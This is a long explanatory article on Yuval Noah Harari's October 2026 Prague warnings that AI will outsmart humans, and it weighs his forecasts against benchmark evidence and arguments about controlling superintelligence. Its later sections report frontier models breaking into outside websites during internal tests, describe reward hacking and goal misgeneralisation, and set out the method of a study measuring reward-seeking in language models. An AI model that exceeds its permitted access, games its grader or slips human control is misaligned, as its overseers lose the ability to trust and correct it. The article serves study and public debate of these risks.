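# Yuval Noah Harari's warning at Forum 2000 that AI will outsmart humans

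## What happened in Prague, and who is Yuval Noah Harari?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke in Prague on 13 October 2026, the last day of the 30th Forum 2000, an annual international conference on democracy and human rights. Martin Ehl (2026) reported in *Největší psychologický experiment po komunismu. Izraelský historik Harari varuje před AI*, an article for the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, that Harari was the day's main guest and predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will "fairly quickly" become smarter than humans. Harari also gave a public lecture in a Prague concert hall that week, and Czech Television broadcast a long interview with him on 17 October. In these appearances he warned that people may lose control of AI and stop understanding it, that AI can manipulate people and draw them into relationships, and that small countries may become dependent on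 the two states that dominate AI.

Harari, born in Israel in 1976, trained as a medieval and military historian. He took his doctorate at Oxford in 2002 and went on to teach history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His early books dealt with soldiers' memoirs and with special operations in the age of chivalry. *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, made him famous, and he followed it with *Homo Deus*, on humanity's future, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, and *Nexus*, a history of information networks that ends with AI. His books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to the World Economic Forum's speaker profile, *Yuval Noah Harari*. He also co-founded Sapienship, a company that runs education and storytelling projects, and is a Distinguished Research Fellow at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end humanity or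 wreck civilisation. He is not a computer scientist, and he argues about AI mostly from history and analogy, taking his technical premises from the people who build the systems.

### Forum 2000 and its 2026 programme

In 1997 Václav Havel, the playwright and former dissident who was then Czech president, invited world leaders to Prague together with the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Elie Wiesel and the Japanese philanthropist Yohei Sasakawa. According to Forum 2000's own history, they wanted to discuss the problems humanity faced on the eve of the new millennium. The first conference met that September. Early meetings dealt largely with globalisation, but by the 2010s most had "democracy" in their titles. Past speakers include the Dalai Lama, Henry Kissinger, Madeleine Albright and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, so it was not unusual for a famous intellectual to speak on the main stage.

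The 2026 conference ran from 11 to 13 October. *30th Forum 2000 Begins Today in Prague* (Prague Daily News, 2026) gives the venue as the Prague Congress Centre. *30th Forum 2000* (Suarez, 2026), adapted from the organisers' press release, lists more than 800 guests from 100 countries. Havel, who died in 2011, would have turned 90 on 5 October, and the organisers took their theme, "Reimagining the Power of the Powerless", from his best-known essay. In it, he argued that an oppressive system depends on the daily compliance of ordinary people, who can therefore weaken it by refusing to live a lie. Much of the conference stayed close to that idea. On the first evening the organisers gave their award for courage and responsibility to the General Strike Coordination Body, a coalition of strike committees and civic groups in Myanmar, and the programme included a separate strand on Ukraine.

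Technology and democracy made up another of the five strands. Forum 2000's *Reimagining Václav Havel's Power of the Powerless* (2026) lists planned sessions on disinformation, AI in election campaigns, foreign interference, and who should answer for the effects of digital platforms. The organisers also planned to discuss the benefits of technology, such as how open-source intelligence tools can expose disinformation and document human rights violations. Nearly all of these topics concern what people do with AI, whether they are governments censoring, campaigns deceiving voters, or companies ignoring harm. Harari's forecast raises a further problem, because an AI that outthinks everyone could be dangerous even if nobody means to misuse it.

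The Czech president, Petr Pavel, also warned about AI when he opened the main programme on Monday 12 October, a day before Harari spoke. Pavel had come in person the year before. This time he was abroad and sent a recorded video, according to Valeš (2026), in *Pavel na konferenci Forum 2000*, published in the tabloid Blesk. Novinky.cz's *AI přináší rizika, která ještě neumíme kontrolovat, varoval prezident Pavel* (2026) reports that he told the audience AI and other technologies can bring enormous benefits, but can also amplify manipulation and surveillance and create risks that people do not yet fully understand or know how to control. This last concern is close to Harari's own.

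### Where he spoke, and who recorded it

Ehl is the main source for the Forum 2000 session. Most of his article in Hospodářské noviny is available only to subscribers. The open part includes the forecast, and a photo caption adds that AI brings "mass intimacy", meaning that it can make people feel it is close to them. The paper also lists the topics covered in the rest of the article, which are how long AI will need to overtake the human brain, what it will do to democracy, and what chance Europe has of not becoming a vassal of the United States or China. "Fairly quickly" is a translation of Ehl's Czech paraphrase, *poměrně rychle*, so it shouldn't be taken as Harari's exact wording or as a specific date.

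Ehl begins by saying that it has lately become a fashion, almost a duty, for intellectuals and the owners of large technology firms to portray AI as the greatest threat to humanity, and he introduces Harari as one of the loudest sceptics. The organisers made little of what Harari said. Suarez names him first among the guests but instead quotes the Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the Czech Senate president Miloš Vystrčil, and Kim Aris, the son of the imprisoned Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi. The same text lists the Dominican president, Luis Abinader, and Benedetta Berti of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly on the closing panel, "The Next 30", and does not mention Harari there.

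Harari's public lecture was separate from the Forum 2000 conference, though the two are easy to confuse because the lecture took place in a hall called Forum Karlín. An institute called Solvo had invited him to Prague, and he spoke to a full house. The best account is Impuls' *Člověk může být jako kuře. Nepochopí, proč jej AI usmrtí, varuje expert* (2026), a report by Vojtěch Štěpán that also ran on the news site iDNES. It dates from 12 October, the day before the Forum 2000 session, so nothing in it can come from that session.

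Harari began the lecture with free will. He argued that people like to think they decide freely, but on social media they often just react to whatever an algorithm shows them to hold their attention. He then discussed the power of the United States and China, the difference between a tool and something that decides for itself, young people's attachments to AI, and regulation. Of the accounts tied to a specific event, Štěpán's covers by far the most topics, and most of what one can safely attribute to Harari in Prague comes from it, though it is a short news report and nearly all paraphrase.

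Daniel Stach's television interview with Harari ran for 54 minutes on *Hyde Park Civilizace*, a talk show on the news channel ČT24, according to Česká televize's programme page, *Yuval Noah Harari*. On 19 October the Czech journalist Jakub Szántó (2026) reposted a clip under Harari's words from the interview, "We need public-service media". The accompanying text also praises such media for their freedom from market pressure, but that praise is outside the quotation marks and seems to be the view of the account that made the original post, a campaign for public broadcasting. Only the quoted sentence should be attributed to Harari.

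On 17 November a news site in Kyrgyzstan published K-News' *Харари* (2026), a longer, detailed Russian summary of what the site calls a recent talk by Harari in Prague. The site does not name the event. The summary includes several things that are in neither Czech report, such as a retelling of Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a passage on banks that hand their decisions to machines, and a prediction about lawyers in Prague.

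The contents of the K-News material point to the Karlín lecture more than to the conference, because K-News and the account of the lecture both have Harari comparing people with chickens. This is weak evidence, since Harari reuses his material, and vassal states, the subject of the K-News headline, appear in both Štěpán's report and Ehl's list of topics. In January 2026 Harari told an audience in Davos that AI is an agent and not merely a tool, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), and he repeated the point in Karlín nine months later. The K-News material is therefore best cited only as "a talk in Prague, according to K-News".

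The accounts also differ in tone. Impuls's headline features the chicken that does not know why it must die. The K-News writer found Harari calmer than usual, with some humour, and more interesting on how people might lose control of a technology they had made than on the prospect of an evil machine destroying them. Both accounts may be fair. In both, the comparison is mainly about the chicken's inability to understand why things happen to it, but someone who reads only the Impuls headline will think Harari is predicting a slaughter.

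### Four terms

Harari talks about "AI" in general. The evidence for and against him usually concerns something more specific, and four terms recur in it.

A *language model* is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language. In training, it repeatedly guesses the next fragment of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right fragment more likely. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Today's chatbots run on language models.

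Engineers use *agent* for a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. An AI model reads the goal, picks an action such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and picks again until it finishes or somebody stops it. Harari uses the word more loosely, for anything that decides by itself. Impuls reports that in Karlín he contrasted AI with a knife, which has no say in what it cuts, while AI can make decisions and come up with new ideas. In Davos, according to Digital Watch's summary, he described agents as able to learn independently, make decisions and be creative. By this looser usage, the software that picks the next video in a feed may already count as an agent, although few engineers would call it one. The difference matters because in Karlín he moved from social media algorithms to machines that outthink humanity. The two have something in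 common, but evidence about the algorithms doesn't automatically apply to the machines.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Some people use the term for AI that can do most paid work, while others reserve it for AI that can do everything a human mind can, so a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition they are using. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task.

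"Smarter than humans" could mean either of these. An AI somewhat better than a typical person at most things would fit Ehl's wording. But K-News reports that Harari cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head three leading AI companies, for the view that their systems will surpass people by orders of magnitude within years, which would be superintelligence. His argument about control depends on this stronger meaning, because people can supervise a colleague who is slightly cleverer than they are, and the chicken comparison only works if the gap is enormous.

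### The claims

Seven claims make up the warning, and the record for some of them is much better than for others.

- **The forecast:** AI will fairly quickly become smarter than humans, as Harari predicted at Forum 2000 according to Ehl.
- **Control:** humanity has no experience, historical or biological, of controlling beings much more intelligent than itself, an argument that Impuls reports from the Karlín lecture.
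- **Understanding:** AI may come to act for reasons that no human can follow, which Harari illustrated with the chicken in Karlín and, in the talk that K-News summarises, with mathematical proofs that people cannot decipher.
- **Manipulation and attachment:** algorithms can "hack" people by exploiting their emotions and weaknesses, as he said in Karlín, and AI can produce closeness on a mass scale, in the words of the caption to Ehl's article.
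- **Jobs:** within ten years cheap AI from abroad could leave lawyers in small countries without work, a prediction that comes only from K-News.
- **Small countries:** a state such as Czechia can become a vassal of an American or Chinese "AI empire", attempt the nearly impossible task of building its own AI infrastructure, or act together with the rest of the European Union, as he told the Karlín audience according to Impuls.
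- **Remedies:** governments should forbid AI to pose as a human being or to form harmful relationships, as he argued in Karlín, and societies need public-service media, as he told Czech Television.

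## How soon does Harari expect AI to be smarter than people, and does the evidence agree?

The open part of Ehl's report from Forum 2000 dates the forecast only as "fairly quickly". Less than two months earlier, Harari had told The Economist that AI would quite likely be smarter than people within ten years, which means by 2036. That date looks cautious on the evidence of late 2026 if "smarter" means as capable as a good professional at most mental work. AI already beats experts on many tests but still falls short in ordinary jobs, and some of the people who build it expect it to close that gap before 2030. If "smarter" means as far ahead of people as people are of chickens, nobody has a measurement that could predict when that will happen.

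### The dates he has given

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, recorded the interview around 20 August 2026, a few weeks after interviewing Elon Musk. She began by asking Harari about Musk's view that in ten years the world would have AI far beyond human ability, extreme abundance, and little human control. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Harari as replying that, on current trends, it was quite likely that in ten years AI would surpass people intellectually and so take control. He then rejected the idea that this was inevitable.

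Harari's forecast is conditional and covers both intelligence and power. In InoSMI's *"ИИ нас победит"* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, he says AI will get the better of people in ten years if they keep accelerating its development as they do now. The Chinese technology column 数智奔流 (2026), in *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*, gives a milder version, in which AI will very likely be smarter than people within ten years and enter more key areas of life. The condition makes the forecast hard to test, because Harari will not have been wrong if governments slow the race and AI has not overtaken people by 2036. For now, one can check whether current trends point where he thinks they do.

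Harari objects to the word "inevitable" mainly because it comes from Musk, who runs one of the largest AI companies. Harari imitated him asking what he, merely the richest man in the world, could possibly do. Harari also found contradictions in what Musk had told Minton Beddoes. Musk expects AI to take over in ten years, yet he fears that Muslim immigration will cause a civil war in Britain in twenty. He wants to save money by cutting aid to Africa, though he expects money to disappear. These contradictions suggest that Musk does not base his politics on his own forecast, but they do not make the forecast wrong, and Harari accepts the same ten years himself.

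In the interview, Harari also gave a nearer date, 2028, which some outlets got wrong. The headline of *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), in Chile's El Mostrador, quotes him in Spanish as saying that by 2028 "we could have crossed some critical thresholds". The summary on cnyes has nearly the same wording and adds that by 2036 it will almost certainly be too late. There, Harari uses 2028 as a reason to act soon, in an appeal to voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. He wanted them to ask politicians whether they would grant AI legal personhood, slow the AI race, and stop companies selling AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) to children.

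InoSMI introduced its translation with a much stronger claim, that humanity may lose control of AI as early as 2028. In the answer printed below that introduction, Harari speaks of ten years and says the outcome is not inevitable. The Spanish wording is safer to repeat because it includes "could" and "some" and does not define the thresholds.

On 5 October, eight days before Forum 2000, the journalist Maria Ressa asked Harari at Union Chapel in London how much time people have to act. "Nobody has any idea," he replied, according to an edited extract in The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He added that those who know what companies are developing are "really freaking out", and that people are still in charge but could lose control within a very short time if they make the wrong decisions.

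The London answer and the ten-year forecast are compatible, because Ressa asked how much time is left to act and Minton Beddoes asked what AI will be able to do. "Nobody has any idea" is harder to reconcile with near certainty that 2036 would be too late, but that near certainty comes from a website's paraphrase, while the London answer is in Harari's own words. The fairest summary is that he thinks AI will probably overtake people within ten years if the race continues, but does not claim to know when the chance to change course will end.

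The philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026), in *HARARI’S 2030s*, discusses a short talk called "By 2030, the World Will Be Unrecognizable" and treats it as Harari's. It may not be genuine. Harari told Minton Beddoes that people had recently sent him a 30-minute fake video of himself giving a speech, and that he had needed a minute and a half to be sure it was not him. The 2030 talk should not count among his forecasts until somebody traces it to an event. Even if it is genuine, a world changed beyond recognition is a different prediction from an AI that is smarter than people.

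### Four meanings of "smarter"

In the Economist interview, Harari defined intelligence as the ability to pursue a goal and overcome obstacles along the way. 数智奔流 reports that he added that AI can already do this better than people. Taken literally, that would mean his forecast had come true before he made it, so he must have something broader in mind when he speaks of the next ten years.

The least demanding meaning of "smarter than people" is that AI does better than people at tasks with fixed instructions and a score. It already does on many tests. A second meaning is that AI does better at most paid mental work, where someone has to work out what the task is, find the material, notice what has gone wrong, and take responsibility for the result. AI had not reached this by November 2026, although it was close in some kinds of work, above all programming.

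"Smarter" can also mean better than the best humans at everything, or superintelligent. AI has not reached that level either, though in parts of mathematics it has proved results that the best mathematicians could not, including the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*. Harari's argument about control relies on this meaning. In London he told Ressa that the gap between AI and people is likely to be at least as big as the gap between people and chickens.

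Harari's forecast is about intelligence, which he distinguishes from consciousness, the ability to feel such things as love, hate, pain and pleasure. He calls AI an intelligent agent without consciousness. He gave Minton Beddoes the example of a social media algorithm whose makers give it the goal of increasing engagement. It pursues that goal by spreading hatred and fear, which hold people's attention, but it feels nothing. A chess program, likewise, is not happy when it wins. Some listeners will still take the forecast to mean that AI will be conscious, because people have both intelligence and consciousness. Harari also expects AI to become so good at imitating feelings that it will deceive millions of people.

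Minton Beddoes asked whether Harari was too sure of this, given that scientists have no agreed definition of consciousness. He answered that one need only ask whether a thing can suffer. But it is as hard to find out whether an AI can suffer as whether it is conscious, and a system that learned from human writing will describe pain fluently in either case. Harari conceded that people cannot be certain even that other people are conscious. He said they judge by relationship, so nearly every dog owner believes the dog is conscious, while people who eat steak may not believe that cows are.

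His argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. It shows that intelligence does not prove consciousness, but it does not show that a given AI lacks it. Minton Beddoes had asked her audience in advance whether AI would ever be conscious. Of about 3,000 people, 40% said never, 33% said it was a matter of time, and 27% were unsure. Harari expected those figures to change greatly once more people had close relationships with AI, though the poll measures only what people believe. His forecast that AI will outsmart humans doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, since a system that feels nothing could still outthink everyone.

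### How fast the scores are rising

The broadest measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, kept by the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. No single benchmark works for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index gets round this by estimating two things together, how capable each model is (*C*) and how difficult each benchmark is (*D*). Ho and colleagues (December 2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

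score = *S*(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where *S* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is one half. Because different benchmarks overlap in the models that have taken them, researchers can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if the two never took the same test.

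Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on this scale. That is five points above the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point gain would take a little over four months.

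Ten more years at 14 points a year would add 140 points, between four and five times the rise since September 2024. This crude extrapolation gives a sense of how much AI could improve by Harari's date. But the index cannot show when AI will pass people, because its units are arbitrary and no point on the scale represents a human. It also doesn't measure anything its benchmarks leave out.

Some individual benchmarks allow a closer comparison with experts. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and its Tier 4 problems are at research level. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch then declared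 the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between the best models.

Humanity's Last Exam covers a much wider range of academic subjects, with expert-level questions in each. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, but tools alone would not produce a jump of that size. No one knows enough to score 74% across all those fields, so AI is already smarter than people in the least demanding sense of the word.

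A common objection to exam results is that the questions have known answers, while real intelligence lies in deciding what to find out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this ability with eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same separate coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. They found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

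Eight tasks is a small sample, and all of them come from a field that AI companies have strong reasons to train for. Still, many people expected humans to keep choosing experiments for longer, and those choices affect how fast the rest of the research goes. A model that picks better experiments helps its makers build the next model sooner, and that model may pick better experiments again.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems independently of their makers, has looked for this effect at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

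Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders must trust METR's reading of it. The estimate also covers only one company and only tasks with clear instructions. It is still the most direct evidence that progress is speeding up, and it makes a forecast based on the trend of the past two years more likely to be too late than too early.

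### Where AI still falls short

Epoch AI also tested models on its own work, and they did much worse. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work. Employees graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of one another. No model met that standard on any task.

The graders reported that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to identify the important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check itself. The one partial success was the analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models did as well as a contractor.

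GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in this test, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with nearly equal benchmark scores can evidently differ a lot in how useful they are at work. But the test comes from one small research organisation with demanding standards. Much paid mental work is more routine than analysing AI trends, so a model that fails this test might still do well in an insurance office.

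As of November 2026, whether Claude Fable 5.2 is smarter than a research analyst at Epoch depends on the definition of "smarter". The model is smarter on set tasks, since no analyst could answer three-quarters of Humanity's Last Exam. But the analyst is better at the analyst's own job, where Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and never reached the required standard.

Even that second answer depends on the standard the employer sets. Suppose a model scores 82 out of 100 on each of ten tasks. A manager who insists on full marks will say it can't do any of them, while one who accepts 80 will say it can do all ten, and may stop hiring. Raising the score to 85 would change neither manager's mind, but raising it to 100 would change the first manager's. This is one reason people who agree about what AI can do may disagree sharply about whether it has caught up with humans.

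If "smarter" means superintelligent, the answer is again no, because AI would have to beat the best person at everything, and the best person still wins on at least one task. If "smarter" includes being conscious, the marks are not evidence either way.

AI is further behind people at physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised systems can do much better in narrow conditions. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Unlike a kitchen or a building site, a factory line presents the same few objects repeatedly.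 Robotics matters little if "smarter" refers only to mental tasks, but it matters a great deal if Harari means that AI will soon be able to do everything people can.

### What other forecasters expect

*'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, which would mean by late 2029 at the latest. He defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people could pass that test, so an AI that did would be well beyond the typical person in at least one respect.

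His co-founder Shane Legg gives an earlier date for something easier. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that he puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65%. He has used the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks expected of a typical person. Such an AI could still be worse than specialists at their own jobs. The two forecasts are therefore closer than their dates make them look, with AI matching a typical person first and the full human range a year or two later.

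Both men know the systems well, and both work for a company that profits if people believe them. Harari makes a similar complaint about Musk. This conflict of interest also weakens Harari's own forecast, because he takes his technical premises from the same small group of company heads. He and Musk both say ten years, but his estimate adds little independent support to Musk's.

Surveys of researchers include people outside this group, but they go out of date quickly. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060. The respondents answered in late 2023, before any of the results described above, and the estimate has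 probably changed again since then, given that it moved 13 years in one year.

The survey still shows how much the wording of a question can affect forecasts. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks and the two dates should be close. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of everything a surgeon or teacher does, including judgement and responsibility, while "task" made them think of something a machine might already do. The phrase "smarter than humans" can be interpreted in even more ways.

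### The case for slower progress

Most of the steepest gains have come on work that is easy to check. A mathematics problem has an answer, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it each time it succeeds, millions of times over. This is harder with a legal strategy, a history book or a hiring decision, where the result may take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as good. METR's doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and the failures that Epoch's staff recorded were mostly of judgement. If this difference persists, AI could become superhuman in mathematics and programming years before it can run a small office without help.

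Physical limits may also slow AI progress. The International Energy Agency expects delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging to limit the growth of data centres, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). AI research needs computing power for its experiments, so even if a model produces better ideas, testing them may have to wait until machines are available.

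In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that organisations adopt even very powerful technologies slowly, because they have to change their rules, habits and equipment first. Recent figures on programming give this some support. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but a weaker reason to doubt Harari's forecast, since an AI could be smarter than people for years before most employers make full use of it.

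Two sources suggest that physical limits such as a shortage of chips slow AI progress less than they first appear to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs, although he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

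The argument from judgement is harder to answer. TasteVal offers some evidence against it, because choosing research experiments takes judgement and the models have improved at it very quickly. But the tasks come from AI research, where experiments give clear results within hours or days, and this progress may not carry over to fields where results are slow and disputed. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will be better than people at most mental work by 2028, a claim that Legg's forecast, with its qualifier "minimal", does not make. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Harari's date of 2036. For judgement to make that date wrong, AI would have to spend ten years failing to learn what a competent employee learns in a few, while its makers used increasingly capable AI to work on the problem.

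## Can people control something more intelligent than themselves?

Harari thinks they can't, at least once the gap is as large as he expects. He is right about much of this but overstates it. AI systems already choose many of their own actions, and training can leave them with aims their makers did not intend. But less intelligent beings do sometimes control more intelligent ones, so precedent alone cannot show that people will lose control of AI. However, nobody has found a case in which the less intelligent side kept control across a gap as wide as Harari predicts.

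### The argument and its history

The Prague reports and Harari's London conversation with Maria Ressa on 5 October contain the same argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is an agent, while earlier technologies were tools.
2. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
3. No less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one.
4. People will therefore lose control of AI unless they stop the race to superintelligence.

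According to The Nerve, Harari said in London that the most important thing to understand is the difference between agents and tools. People decide whether to use nuclear energy to produce cheap electricity or to kill millions, he said, but AI can make such decisions by itself. He made the same point in his Karlín lecture with the example of a knife.

In the Prague talk that K-News summarises, Harari illustrated the danger with Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Mickey Mouse, tired of carrying water, brings a broom to life to do it for him and goes to sleep. The broom keeps fetching water, Mickey doesn't know the spell to stop it, and he nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes back. Harari added that the broom in the story blindly follows its first order, while AI is a broom that learns, develops and does things people cannot understand.

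He needs that addition because the original broom is no cleverer than Mickey. Mickey loses control because he gave an order with no end and had no way to cancel it, which can happen with quite simple machines. Harari had already used Goethe's poem, on which Disney based the film, in *Nexus*, where he objected to the ending because it encourages people to wait for a sorcerer to save them.

Harari used the chicken to illustrate two different claims. In Karlín, Impuls reported, it was an example of a being that cannot understand why someone kills it. In London, he used it as an example of a being that cannot control a more intelligent one, telling Ressa that "chickens don't control humans." A person who doesn't understand an AI might still be able to switch it off, so the second claim needs separate support.

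According to K-News, Harari also argued against optimists who expect superintelligence to fix the climate and cure cancer. He said people cannot direct or restrain a system that much cleverer than they are, so they cannot count on it to do either. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to follow instructions, but it doesn't rule out a system whose own goals include curing cancer and that needs no direction.

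The argument is much older than Harari. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

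Bostrom also explained why a more intelligent machine might act against people, a point Harari mostly makes by analogy. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have human welfare among its goals. He also argued that most goals give a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it achieve them. On this account, the danger comes from the system's goals, and its intelligence determines how well it achieves them.

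### Is AI an agent or a tool?

There is no sharp line between tools and agents. A thermostat reacts to the temperature by switching the heating on, but it doesn't make plans. The difference depends on which decisions a system makes. When someone asks a current AI agent to repair a faulty program, the person has decided that the program needs repairing, but the agent decides which files to read, what to change, how to test the result and when to stop. Today's agents mostly decide how to reach a goal, and people still choose most of the goals.

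People are leaving a growing share of decisions to AI systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the problem was no longer a thought experiment. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, his account of the hearing, Hobbhahn (2026) wrote that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's staff still set the company's aims and can halt any project, but leading research involves deciding what to try next, which a knife cannot do.

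Agents have also done things that nobody asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their best models had broken into outside websites several times during internal cybersecurity tests. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, writes that this could mean either that the companies ran their tests with slapdash security or that their models are close to slipping out of their control. The companies broadly take the second view, and Sam suspects that publicity may be part of the reason. Jerry Kaplan also thinks that people read too much into these incidents, and told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the pessimists are wrong.

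Both readings could be correct. Poor security explains why the models could reach outside websites, but not why they tried. Harari's contrast holds up well on this point, since a knife does nothing on its own even when it is left unsecured, though the incidents were less dramatic than the headlines.

People count as agents even though their goals come from sources such as genes and upbringing. The same reasoning answers a better objection to calling an AI an agent, which is that its goals come from its training and instructions, so whatever it decides, it is carrying out somebody else's wishes. Control depends on whether training produces the goals the developers intended.

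### Where an AI's aims come from

Developers give agents much of their skill through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards success. A grader, usually an automatic program, scores each attempt. The model acquires whatever tendencies earned high scores, rather than a goal someone wrote into it, and those tendencies may differ from what the developers intended.

In a well-known example, researchers rewarded an agent in a simple video game for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right. It had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin, and its perfect training scores didn't show this.

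A more worrying failure is that language models can learn to pursue high scores from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues its developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

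They took a model and trained two copies of it on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the documents for one copy, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of programming while the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, and none of them described how an AI behaves, so the model could not simply imitate what it read. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

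gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, leadership wants the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants *f*)

where *f* is a style, such as using double rather than single quotation marks, and *R* is the share of answers that use it. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To avoid distortion when a share is close to 0 or 100%, they reported most gaps on a logarithmic scale. They also ran versions in which users or a fictional EU law took the place of one of the two sides.

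The setup needs users and the grader to have opposing preferences. In early trials, when the documents described only one party's taste, models assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please users. Making it explicit that users want something else rules out that explanation.

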